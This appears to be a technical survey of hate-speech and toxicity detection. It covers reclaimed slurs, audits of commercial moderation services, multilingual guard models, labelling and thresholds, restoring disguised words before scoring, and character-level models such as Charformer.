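*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested whether software can learn from real posts to recognise when a writer is using a term for LGBTQ+ people in a reclaimed way. The organisers collected 4,983 posts containing such terms, many of them slurs, and five native speakers labelled each post. The organisers tried to balance the groups of labellers by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+. Nineteen teams took part. The table gives the best F1 on the text alone, averaged over the two labels (reclaimed and not reclaimed), and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between labellers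 and is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Language | Reclaimed posts | Best F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 346 of 1,811 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 221 of 1,461 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| English | 147 of 1,711 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The best system in English scored only modestly higher than the 0.48 or so it would have got by always answering "not reclaimed". But agreement among labellers was as low as 0.16, so a perfect score would require matching majority votes that many of them disputed.

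The Italian result may also overstate how well the systems recognize reclaimed language. In the test posts, the altered spellings "forcio", "forcia" and "forci" were reclaimed in all 61 cases, while "trans" was reclaimed in 5 of 456. A system could do well by learning which label usually goes with each word, but it would fail once hostile users adopted the friendly spellings.

More than half of the systems did worse when they used the writers' profile biographies, which the organisers supplied in Italian and Spanish, and none gained more than about 0.03. Information about the writer should help, since the meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who is using it, but some teams blamed the results on uninformative biographies such as "Music lover". Using profiles this way would also require a site to infer people's sexuality, which is a serious intrusion for such a small gain.

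### The audit of five commercial services

Many sites buy moderation services instead of training their own detector. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million English queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four labelled datasets, two of which are in the table. HateXplain consists of short posts with mostly explicit hatred, while much of the hatred in SBIC is implied.

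| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective API | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Compared with HateXplain, all five services missed a larger share of the hatred in SBIC and flagged a smaller share of the harmless posts. A buyer who tested OpenAI's service only on HateXplain would have found it oversensitive, but would not have learned that it missed half of the hatred in SBIC.

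The researchers suspected that the services relied on the names of groups, so they changed only the group term in each sentence, replacing one for a majority with one for a minority. Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised the scores in every service, with "gay" adding 0.24 on average. Terms for Latin American people mostly scored no higher than the word for white people. OpenAI's scores changed least overall. In another dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of which were harmless.

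Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged and recorded the apparent reason for each mistake. These were some of their categories:

| Type of harmless text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Counter-speech (replies that oppose hatred) | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
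| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of each service's false alarms, so they do not measure the chance that a message in dialect will be flagged. Google's 1% for dialect may be low only because its service raised so many other false alarms. The readers also disagreed with some of the original labels, and considered 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms hateful.

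None of the four datasets pairs dialect text with a standard version, so the audit cannot measure how much worse each service treats dialect speakers. It does show that commercial services had the weaknesses researchers had documented in open models years earlier. Twitch's AutoMod showed a similar weakness in its own audit, where it flagged most of the harmless statements about identity. The services may have changed since 2024, but a buyer can check by repeating the swap with a few hundred sentences from their own site.

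### Five open detectors in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues extended the comparison to other languages. They tested a lexicon, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to check what people send to a chatbot. The test cases came from HateCheck and its multilingual version. The harmless cases included counter-speech, friendly profanity and neutral mentions of groups. The hateful cases were implicit, with no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table gives the share of harmless cases flagged, followed by the share of hateful cases missed.

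| Detector | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex lexicon | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The lexicon lists its Hindi words in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, so it matched no Hindi written in Latin letters. Judged only by false alarms, it would have seemed to treat Hindi speakers best. The three guard models also flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, and missed more of the hatred.

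These error rates depend on the threshold, so the researchers also measured how well each detector ranked the cases. They used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They compared each detector's AUC with the accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases, averaged over hateful and harmless cases. In 51 of the 55 combinations of detector and language, the detector did reliably worse than the native speakers.

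More capable models improved detection much more in some languages than in others. The average AUC across nine languages rose from 0.65 with the small Qwen3Guard model to 0.81 with the large one, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. PolyGuard also scored 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, although its training had covered both languages. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the cases were understandable.

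Three of the four combinations that did not fall short were in French. This is weak evidence that the detectors work well, because the French labellers had themselves marked 55% of the harmless cases as hateful. The test was also deliberately difficult, using harmless text full of loaded words and hateful text without any, so ordinary messages should produce far fewer errors. The guard models were also not built for this task.

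### Whether both errors have one cause

Sabadin and two colleagues argue that detectors silence some communities and fail to protect others because they judge a message by its vocabulary and form instead of by what it does. They propose defining harm by behaviour, such as a threat or a request for secrecy. All three have an interest in this conclusion, since two founded or co-founded Tuteliq, a company that develops detectors of this kind, and hold senior posts there, and the third advises it. They disclose these ties, and the paper does not test a Tuteliq product.

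The argument is partly right. A detector that ranks hateful and harmless text almost at random must make many errors at any threshold, and the threshold determines how many are false alarms and how many are missed hatred. The lexicon and the classifier both fit this description. Across the eleven languages, the lexicon tended to miss less hateful text where it flagged more harmless text (a correlation of −0.91), and the classifier showed the same tradeoff (−0.73).

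But a tradeoff spreads the two errors over different communities. The paper claims that both tend to fall on the same people, and its supporting example is PolyGuard in Arabic, where the model flagged the highest share of harmless cases and missed a high share of hatred. This example is weak because PolyGuard missed far more hatred in Hindi (40%) than in Arabic (16%), and the paper's shuffling test found that the differences between languages in PolyGuard's false alarms were no larger than chance would produce.

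Poor ranking can have causes other than reliance on vocabulary. A model may not understand Hindi in Latin letters well enough to recognise an implied insult, in which case more text of that kind would help and a new definition of harm would not. The researchers acknowledge that recognising behaviour still requires understanding the language. They did not test a behavioural detector, because suitable test sets for harms such as scams and grooming do not exist. Whether or not their theory is right, they advise anyone who reduces false alarms for a community to measure whether the change also lets more abuse through.

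### Telling labellers the dialect

The easiest remedy is to give labellers information they lack. Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of workers label 1,351 tweets. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly. The table covers the tweets in African American English.

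| What workers were told | Could offend someone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Knowing the dialect reduced the share of texts that workers thought could offend someone by 9.4 percentage points. It had no statistically significant effect on the share that offended the workers themselves, whereas knowing the writer's likely race did.

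The experiment did not establish which labels were right. Some workers may have recognised friendly speech, while others, as Sap and colleagues suggest, may have excused real insults to avoid appearing prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white. The researchers also did not train a detector on the new labels, so the effect on false alarms and missed abuse is unknown. A site that tries this should include insults written in the dialect, with labels agreed by speakers of that dialect, and check that workers still mark them as toxic.

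### Local labellers and local data

People who speak a dialect can recognise both its friendly uses and its insults. AfriHate, a 2025 collection of hate speech and abuse in fifteen African languages, relied on native speakers who knew the regional culture. As Sabadin and colleagues report, AfriHate found that detectors' performance depended heavily on the language. It also noted documented cases in the Global South where moderation was absent and others where keywords taken out of context led to censorship. *SEAHateCheck*, the test for Southeast Asian languages, found the lowest accuracy in Tagalog.

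These projects show that local tests uncover errors that an English test would miss. They do not measure how much a detector improves when local people replace outside labellers. To measure that, a developer would need to have both groups label the same messages, train one detector on each set of labels, and compare the detectors on messages that neither was trained on.

Annotators who belong to a community or know the subject can still produce biased labels. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues examined, yet the detector trained on it called tweets in African American English sexist almost twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English (2.3% against 1.2%). Members of a group also disagree, as the low agreement on reclaimed slurs in English suggests. Instead of treating a three-to-two majority as the correct label, a developer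 can keep the individual votes and send messages with divided votes to a moderator.

The labelling need not be expensive. The MultiPRIDE organisers paid an average of about £9.60 an hour. If each label took half a minute, collecting five labels for each of their 4,983 posts on one yes-or-no question would take about 208 hours and cost about £2,000 at that rate. Finding enough qualified speakers of a small dialect is likely to be harder than paying them, and the work needs repeating as the vocabulary changes.

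### Separate thresholds

A site could set a higher threshold for dialect A and a lower one for dialect B. Suppose the higher threshold cuts false alarms in dialect A from 80 to 20 but raises missed messages from 10 to 50, so total errors fall from 90 to 70. Suppose also that the lower threshold cuts missed messages in dialect B from 86 to 40 but raises false alarms from 4 to 40, so total errors fall from 90 to 80. Results for both dialects are now closer to those for the standard variety, but no threshold can remove the remaining errors without adding others.

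How much separate thresholds help depends on how well the detector ranks messages within each variety. The toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested typically scored harmless cases at 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a common threshold treated the two languages differently. Its AUC was 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could equalize the false positive rates, but the detector would still be little better than guessing on these difficult cases.

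Measured evidence is scarce. In *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride*, HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2026) set different thresholds for detecting reclaimed slurs in English (0.58), Spanish (0.50) and Italian (0.42). They report that this raised F1 by 2 to 5 points without retraining. But the team's two ranked English entries came last in the competition, with F1 scores of 0.45 and 0.40, below the score from always answering "not reclaimed". The experiment also tested whole languages, which are easier to tell apart than dialects.

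To set thresholds by dialect, the site would first have to identify the dialect of each message, and many messages are too short or mixed for that. Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that widely used language identifiers are more likely to mistake African American English for a language other than English. Choosing a threshold by a writer's apparent dialect also comes close to choosing it by race, and a hostile user could imitate the dialect to get a more lenient threshold. Setting thresholds by forum or channel avoids guessing about individuals, provided the moderators know how people there write.

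### Naming the variety in the prompt

When the detector is a language model, the operator can add a sentence such as "This message is in Singlish" or include a short glossary of local terms. This is easy to try, but its effect on toxicity detection is uncertain. Faisal and colleagues told their models that the statements were "in various dialects" and asked them to rate how much dialect influenced their judgement. They did not name the variety or compare the results with those from a prompt that didn't mention dialect.

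One MultiPRIDE team used Claude 4.5 Haiku and added information to the prompt about reclaimed terms found in the post, using a database of Spanish and English terms. Ferrando and colleagues ranked it first in English, with an F1 of 0.64 against 0.58 for the organisers' own trained classifier. It was only slightly ahead of their classifier in Spanish (0.71 against 0.70) and behind it in Italian (0.79 against 0.87), which the database did not cover. The ranking does not show how much of the team's performance came from the added information and how much from the model.

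An operator can separate them by scoring the matched messages twice, with and without the added sentence. The toxic messages matter as much as the harmless ones, because a model told that a term is friendly in some dialect may also pass it when someone uses it as an insult.

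## Restoring disguised words before scoring

Software can undo many disguises before the detector scores the message, a step called normalisation. If it turns "You are an id\*ot" back into "You are an idiot", a classifier trained on plain insults can score the message without retraining. Normalisation can work on any disguise that leaves enough of the word to recognise. It also adds a new kind of error, because the software will sometimes mistake harmless words for disguised insults.

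### The steps in order

1. Save a copy of the original message.
2. Standardise the Unicode forms. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several versions of the same letter. A conversion called NFKC replaces full-width letters and many decorative fonts with plain letters.
3. Remove invisible characters, which break up a word for software but not for readers.
4. Map look-alike letters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а", to Latin ones.
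5. List the letters that each digit or symbol inside a word might stand for. A "1" could be "i" or "l", and an asterisk could be anything.
6. Shorten repeated letters, trying both one and two. "Idiooot" needs one "o", but "foool" needs two.
7. Rejoin runs of single letters, such as "i d i o t".
8. Compare each unfamiliar word with a dictionary that includes offensive words, and accept the closest entry if it is close enough.
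9. Score both the original and the restored message.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), or Unicode Technical Standard 39, provides a procedure for handling invisible characters and look-alikes. It reduces each string to a "skeleton" by separating accents from their letters, deleting invisible characters, replacing each remaining character with a prototype shared by its look-alikes, and separating accents again. Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons match. "Paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" has the same skeleton as the Latin spelling, so a site can compute skeletons for the words in its lexicon and look for them in the skeletons of messages.

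A skeleton may still be misspelled. The standard maps the digit 1 to the letter "l", so "sh1t" becomes "shlt", which does not match "shit". The Unicode Consortium describes skeletons as an intermediate form that is unsuitable for display and can change between Unicode versions. A site should use skeletons to find matches and pass the matching dictionary word to the detector.

Standardising character forms with NFKC before mapping look-alikes avoids some mistakes. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the blogger paultendo counted 31 of the look-alike table's roughly 6,565 characters that NFKC converts differently. One is the old long s, "ſ", which looks like an "f" but is an "s". Applying NFKC first turns "ſtupid" into "stupid", while applying the look-alike table first turns it into "ftupid".

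Some languages need exceptions. Removing an invisible character from one Persian word changes its meaning from "a letter" to "names of". Mapping every Cyrillic letter to a Latin one would garble real Russian. A site with Russian users could map only words that mix the two alphabets, but it would then miss disguised words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. Most disguises in Chinese rely on sound, so a romanised copy of the message is more useful than a table of look-alike characters.

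### Edit distance

The edit distance between two words is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A program finds it by filling in a grid. D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of the first word and the first j characters of the second:

D(i, j) = min( D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c )

The three options are a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. The cost c is 0 if the two characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The first row and column simply count up from zero. For "sh1t" and "shit", the grid looks like this:

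| | (start) | s | h | i | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| h | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| t | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The answer, in the bottom right corner, is 1. But "sh1t" is also one edit from "shot" and "shut". Weighted edit distance separates them by giving likely disguises lower weights. Suppose replacing "1" with "i" or "@" with "a" has a weight of 0.1, replacing "@" with any other vowel has a weight of 0.3, and every other edit has a weight of 1. These weights are invented, but a developer can estimate real ones from disguises that users have written.

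| Written | Candidate | Plain distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| sh1t | shit | 1 | 0.1 |
| sh1t | shot, shut | 1 | 1 |
| sh1t | shirt | 2 | 1.1 |
| f@ck | fuck | 1 | 0.3 |
| f@ck | feck | 1 | 0.3 |
| f@ck | fact | 2 | 1.1 |

With a limit of 0.5, "sh1t" matches only "shit", but "f@ck" matches both "fuck" and "feck", a milder Irish swear word. The site can choose the more common word or use the rest of the sentence to decide.

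"F@ck" also shows why the program should consider several possible letters for each symbol. If it had immediately replaced "@" with "a", it would be looking for the nearest word to "fack". "Fuck" is one edit away, but so are "back", "face" and "fact", and the program would have no record that the vowel was the doubtful letter.

The comparison should skip words that are already in the dictionary. "Duck" and "shirt" are each one edit from a swear word, and a filter with a loose limit would otherwise treat both as disguises. Words with more letters masked remain ambiguous whatever the weights, since "s\*\*t" fits "suit", "salt" and "seat" as well as the swear word. *Data Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* describes a related problem in trained systems, which have difficulty choosing a word by spelling alone when it was not in their training data. An asterisk may not replace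 a letter. Nozza and Hovy found published papers where one had been added to a complete word by mistake, so deleting an asterisk should have a low weight too.

### Why both versions need a score

Restoration can remove the evidence of an insult. If a program restores a masked obscenity as "putty", the message looks harmless. If it corrects "repubLIEcan", a spelling from *NoisyHate*, to "republican", the accusation of lying is lost. If the site scores both versions and flags a message when either score is above the threshold, a bad restoration cannot hide anything the detector would have caught in the original. Keeping both scores also lets a moderator see whether a flag came from the original or the restored text.

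Flagging a message when either version looks bad can never reduce false alarms, but scoring only the restored version sometimes does. *ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on real Chinese text messages, some of them disguised scams, gambling offers or pornography. Of 250 harmless messages, the classifier wrongly flagged 17 when given the original text and 7 when given only the restored text. The harmless messages contained typing errors and unusual characters, and correcting these may have made the messages look less suspicious. Flagging on either version would have produced at least 17 false alarms. A site should therefore score both versions of its test messages and compare rules for combining the scores, such as requiring a higher score from the restored version or sending disagreements to a moderator.

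### Names, numbers and the Scunthorpe problem

Restoring disguised words worsens the Scunthorpe problem, in which a filter finds an obscenity inside a harmless word, because each step creates new strings that can match an obscenity. Removing the space from "push it" leaves "pushit", which ends in a swear word. Rejoining only single letters prevents this. If "5" can stand for "s", the A55, a main road in North Wales, becomes "ass". An exception for known road names and product codes prevents that mistake.

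Names are a recurring difficulty. In 2004, Hotmail would not let a Scottish man named Craig Cockburn (pronounced "Coburn") register his surname, and at first told him to spell it with a zero. A filter that converts digits back to letters would change the zero to an "o" and block him again. Matching words by sound can also block names. In 2008, the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's own name because its filter matched the sound of the first syllable to a swear word. The town had to add the name to a list of permitted words.

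Matching whole words and keeping a list of permitted names will prevent many of these errors. The program should also leave web addresses unchanged. Restored text should go only to the detector and never appear on the published page. In 2008, a news site that automatically replaced the word "gay" published an article that called the sprinter Tyson Gay "Tyson Homosexual".

### When a small error rate is too large

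When most messages are harmless, restoration can cause many false alarms even if it rarely makes a mistake. In an invented example, a site receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 are toxic, and 2,000 of the toxic ones are disguised. Restoration lets the detector catch 1,600 disguised messages it would have missed. It also causes 1,980 new false alarms, which is 0.2% of the 990,000 harmless messages.

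| | Extra messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Disguised and toxic | 1,600 |
| Harmless | 1,980 |
| Total | 3,580 |

Restoration works on four in five disguised messages and causes a false flag on one in 500 harmless ones, yet only 45% of the extra flags are correct. If the site deletes flagged messages automatically, the extra deletions include more harmless messages than toxic ones. If moderators spend 20 seconds on each extra flag, they need about 20 hours to check them all. Reducing the rate of false flags on harmless messages to 0.02% would leave 198 false flags and make 89% of the extra flags correct.

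A small test cannot confirm a rate this low. As a rule of thumb, if n harmless messages produce no new false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a site would need to test about 1,500 messages without a new false alarm to conclude that the rate is below 0.2%. The messages should be a random sample of the site's ordinary messages. A test set full of awkward names is useful for finding bugs but will exaggerate the overall rate.

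### Rules and sequence alignment

Hand-written rules restore text with the least computation. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a set that Meta researchers wrote to process text before it reaches existing classifiers. The rules delete invisible characters, replace look-alike characters with the letters they resemble, and remove punctuation from inside words. They also match masked versions of words on a fixed list, provided the first and last letters are intact and the length is unchanged. One server without a graphics processor handled about 77 texts a second.

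The table gives the scores of one of their hate speech models with and without the rules.

| Disguise | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Invisible characters | 46.9 | 80.4 |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 59.3 | 79.1 |
| Decorative fonts | 50.4 | 78.9 |
| Punctuation inside words | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| Spaces inside words | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Keyboard symbols for letters | 56.2 | 56.2 |
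| Typing errors | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The rules almost completely repaired disguises that use characters few people type by accident, and left plain text unharmed. They recovered little when someone added spaces or punctuation, and nothing when someone used "@" for "a" or misspelled a word. The rules did not cover those last two disguises, which is a serious gap because people can type them on any keyboard.

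Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write 98 hateful texts that would get past the system, and gave them the code halfway through. On these texts, the rules raised the average score across five models only from 39.5% to 41.3%. The specialists had often used disguises that the rules did not cover.

Sequence alignment can handle more of these disguises. It uses a grid much like the one for edit distance, but a match can begin and end anywhere in the message, so the program can find a disguised word without being given its starting position. If skipping a space or a dot lowers the match score only slightly, the program can match "i.d i o t" without a separate step to rejoin the letters. Nozza and Hovy trace the approach to algorithms that compare genetic sequences.

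Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, placed a matching program of this kind in front of Perspective API. They took 24 toxic comments and made 1,000 lightly disguised and 1,000 heavily disguised versions of each. The program restored the average toxicity score to within 0.03 of the original for 21 of the 24 comments with light disguises and for 20 with heavy ones. Processing took nearly twice as long, partly because of the delay in calling a second web service.

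The test favoured the program because Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built its list of toxic terms from the same 24 comments, so every disguised word was on the list. They also did not test harmless text with similar spellings, such as "push it", and a match that can start anywhere is the kind most likely to find a swear word there. They left swapped letters and letters drawn with several symbols to future work.

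### Trained models and language models

A trained restorer learns from pairs of disguised and standard text, so nobody has to write a rule for each disguise. *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested several methods on social media text in 17 languages and language mixtures. It covers everyday misspellings and abbreviations, not deliberate disguises. The score is the share of the task that a method solves, with 100 for perfect restoration, 0 for leaving the text alone, and a negative value if the method makes more wrong changes than right ones.

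| Method | Average | English | Thai | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common replacement in the training data | 38.3 | 64.9 | 41.9 | 6.4 |
| ByT5, a byte-level model trained to restore words | 53.6 | 70.4 | 6.9 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4o with a word detector and a lookup table | 53.5 | 69.4 | 44.0 | −8.7 |

The simple lookup table scored within six points of the best method in English, so it is worth trying before using anything larger. It was also the only one of the three methods that did more good than harm in Korean.

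Models trained to restore words also depend heavily on the altered forms in their training data. *Comprehensive Evaluation on Lexical Normalization* (2025) found that, for three models on Japanese text, about 70–80% of the words restored correctly had appeared in the same altered form in the training data, compared with about 30% or less of the words they got wrong. Such models are therefore likely to do much worse on new disguises than their test scores suggest.

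GPT-4o's result came from a system in which a small model first picked out the words that needed changing, a table handled the common ones, and GPT-4o restored the rest. Without the table, the system's average score fell to 49.1. Sending only the selected words cut tokens by 95%, to about 3.7 million. The full test cost about $9.30, while sending all the tokens would have cost roughly $195 at the same input price. Selecting words first also helps stop the language model from changing words that were already fine.

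Buaphet and colleagues found that when language models failed to restore a word, the models had often refused to answer or ignored the instructions. Refusals may be more common with slurs, which models learn to avoid writing. A site should keep the original text whenever the model's answer is missing or malformed.

Lee and colleagues tested how well several models restored deliberately disguised words in KOTOX, their Korean dataset. On a 100-point scale of overlap with the original spelling, native speakers scored 82. GPT-4.1 scored 41.8 without examples and 52.6 with five, and the best of three smaller models trained on the dataset scored 40.0. Newer models may do better than GPT-4.1, but a site cannot assume that a prompted language model will restore disguised words as well as its users can.

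Huang and colleagues measured how restoring messages first affects the accuracy and speed of classification. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, to restore messages and another to classify them. Restoring first raised accuracy from 75.8% to 83.4%, but increased the average time per message from 0.67 to 1.42 seconds under heavy load. A single model that was trained to restore text, but classified messages without writing out the restored version, was faster and more accurate than the two-step system. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, reached 92.2% without restoration, so an operator that can afford to run such a model on every message may not need the extra step. These results are all for scams, gambling and pornography, and results for insults could differ.

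Their instructions to the model are useful for any prompted restorer. The model should change only what it is confident about and must not add details, such as an amount or an organisation, that the message did not contain. A toxicity prompt could likewise forbid adding an insult unless the disguised word supports it, because a detector will score an invented insult as if the user had written it.

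For an English-language site, rules for invisible and look-alike characters are a sensible default, since they take little compute and did not visibly damage plain text. Weighted matching can then handle symbols and masked letters, and a language model can interpret the few words that still have several plausible readings.

### What restoration cannot repair

Code words pass through every step unchanged, because they are already in the dictionary. Replacing "accountant" with "sex worker", its coded meaning on TikTok, would mislabel every real accountant. Converting a watermelon emoji to the word "watermelon" helps a detector whose tokenizer lacks the symbol, but it doesn't reveal what the emoji stands for. Restoring the number 88 is worse, because a program that turns digits back into letters might change it to "BB" and remove the code that a moderator needed to see.

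Regional words can cause both false alarms and missed profanity. A program whose dictionary lacks "feck" may restore it as the stronger "fuck" and get a mild remark flagged. If the dictionary lacks the British swear word "bollocks", the closest match for "b\*llocks" is "bullocks", so the detector receives a harmless word. Even a complete dictionary would not settle this case, because both words are equally close to the masked spelling. Only the rest of the message can show which one the writer meant.

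## Training models on characters and disguised examples

Normalisation must produce a single spelling before the detector scores the message. A developer can instead change the detector, either by giving it characters rather than tokens or by training it on messages that contain disguised words.

### Overlapping letter sequences

One of the simplest character-level methods represents a word by its trigrams, the overlapping sequences of three characters within it. With "#" marking each end of the word, three examples give:

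| Word | Trigrams | Shared with "idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| idiot | #id, idi, dio, iot, ot# | 5 of 5 |
| id\*ot | #id, id\*, d\*o, \*ot, ot# | 2 of 5 |
| idiom | #id, idi, dio, iom, om# | 3 of 5 |

If a tokenizer keeps "idiot" whole but splits "id\*ot" into "id", "\*" and "ot", the two spellings share no tokens. They still share some character trigrams, because each character belongs to at most three. A word of n letters has n trigrams, so changing one letter leaves at least n − 3 of them intact. "Idiot" is short enough to lose most of its trigrams, but "worthless" keeps six of nine when someone writes "w0rthless".

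Overlap alone cannot identify an insult, since the harmless word "idiom" shares more trigrams with "idiot" than the masked spelling "id\*ot" does. A classifier therefore learns from labelled messages how much each trigram should raise or lower the toxicity score. It may learn that "iom" is harmless, but it can learn about "d\*o" only if the training data contains masked words.

### From characters to bytes

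A convolutional network learns its own character patterns, called filters, and can detect partial matches. Each filter slides along the text and produces a high value where the characters resemble its pattern. A filter that responds to "idiot" can still respond fairly strongly to "id\*ot" because four of the five characters match.

According to *Charformer* (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2021), early models that learned directly from characters performed poorly. Developers mostly switched to networks that built a representation of each word from its characters, but these still needed a tokenizer. Two later models, CANINE and ByT5, work without one. CANINE takes Unicode characters, and ByT5 takes bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain Latin letter occupies one byte, and a letter in another script usually two or three. Sequences of the 256 possible byte values can represent any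 emoji, so ByT5 never has to replace one with an "unknown" marker.

Tao and colleagues trained the character-based model CANINE and three token-based models in the same way to judge whether sentences had similar meanings. When they altered one character in ten at random, CANINE kept 70% of its clean-text performance, while the token-based models kept 49% to 55%. All four were about equally robust to missing words, which suggests that CANINE's advantage came from how it handles spelling.

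### The cost of longer input

English text has about four characters per token, so a character-level model processes a sequence about four times as long as a token-level model does. Most current language models use attention, which compares every unit in the sequence with every other. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so the character-level model makes about sixteen times as many.

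| Input for the same message | Length | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 10,000 |
| Characters | 400 | 160,000 |
| Characters, shortened by half | 200 | 40,000 |
| Characters, shortened to a quarter | 100 | 10,000 |

The rest of the model processes each unit separately, so its computation grows only fourfold. Attention is a small part of the computation for short chat messages, so the total should grow by a factor much closer to four than to sixteen.

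Byte models require even more computation in some languages. *Egalitarian Language Representation in Language Models*, a 2024 comparison of tokenizers, reports that ByT5 needs about three times as much input for Tamil as for English. CANINE avoids this problem by counting each character as one unit, however many bytes it occupies.

### How Charformer groups bytes

Charformer reduces the cost by shortening the sequence before attention begins. Unlike a tokenizer, it has no fixed vocabulary, and it learns how to group the bytes during the same training that teaches it to classify text. It represents each byte as a list of numbers and processes them in five steps:

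1. Blend each byte's numbers with those of its neighbours, which preserves some information about their order.
2. Divide the text into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four, and average the numbers within each block.
3. Score the blocks that contain each position, and convert the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Mix the blocks at each position according to those weights.
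5. Average neighbouring positions, typically in pairs, which halves the length.

If X(b, i) is the block of size b at position i and p(b, i) is its score, the weight and the mixture are

P(b, i) = e^p(b, i) / Σ e^p(k, i), summed over the block sizes k from 1 to 4

X̂(i) = Σ P(b, i) · X(b, i), summed over the block sizes b from 1 to 4.

If a message begins with "id\*ot", the asterisk belongs to the blocks "\*", "\*o", "id\*" and "id\*o". With invented scores of 0, 1, 2 and 1, their weights are about 7%, 20%, 53% and 20%. The mixture is mostly "id\*" but includes the other three blocks, whereas a tokenizer uses a single split.

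Tay and colleagues tested the design on reader comments labelled for toxicity. The token-based model T5 classified 81.2% correctly, a byte-based version of T5 82.8%, and Charformer 83.0%. Nearly all the improvement came from switching to bytes. Charformer's learned grouping mainly reduced the computation needed to run the model.

However, shortening the sequence can discard spelling detail. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) measured this loss of detail in designs that shorten text much more than Charformer does, down to about one unit per word. They trained small models from scratch and gave them simple spelling tasks, such as inserting a letter into a word.

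| Design | Average score | Speed in use, relative to plain bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bytes throughout | 76.6 | 1.0 |
| Byte and word layers alternating | 68.1 | 1.9 |
| Word layers from early on, bytes again at the end | 54.9 | 1.9 |
| Tokens | 39.7 | 3.6 |

The two shortened designs run at the same speed, but the one with alternating layers keeps much more spelling detail. A toxicity detector only has to recognise a word, which is easier than editing it, so it may lose less than these scores suggest.

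### Charformer in Perspective API

In December 2021, Jigsaw introduced a Charformer model in Perspective for ten languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese. The main English score still came from the older model, so *HateCheck*'s 2020 results for Perspective don't show how well Charformer performs.

In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) tested how well Charformer handles disguised English. They used a program to replace between 0 and 50% of the letters in a set of reader comments with similar-looking characters, and sometimes to delete vowels or replace them with asterisks. They compared Charformer with the existing Perspective model, a multilingual BERT and mT5-small, a multilingual version of T5. None had been trained specifically on these disguises. With plain spelling, all four were about equally good at ranking toxic comments above harmless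 ones. All four got worse as more letters changed, but Charformer was the best at every level of disguise.

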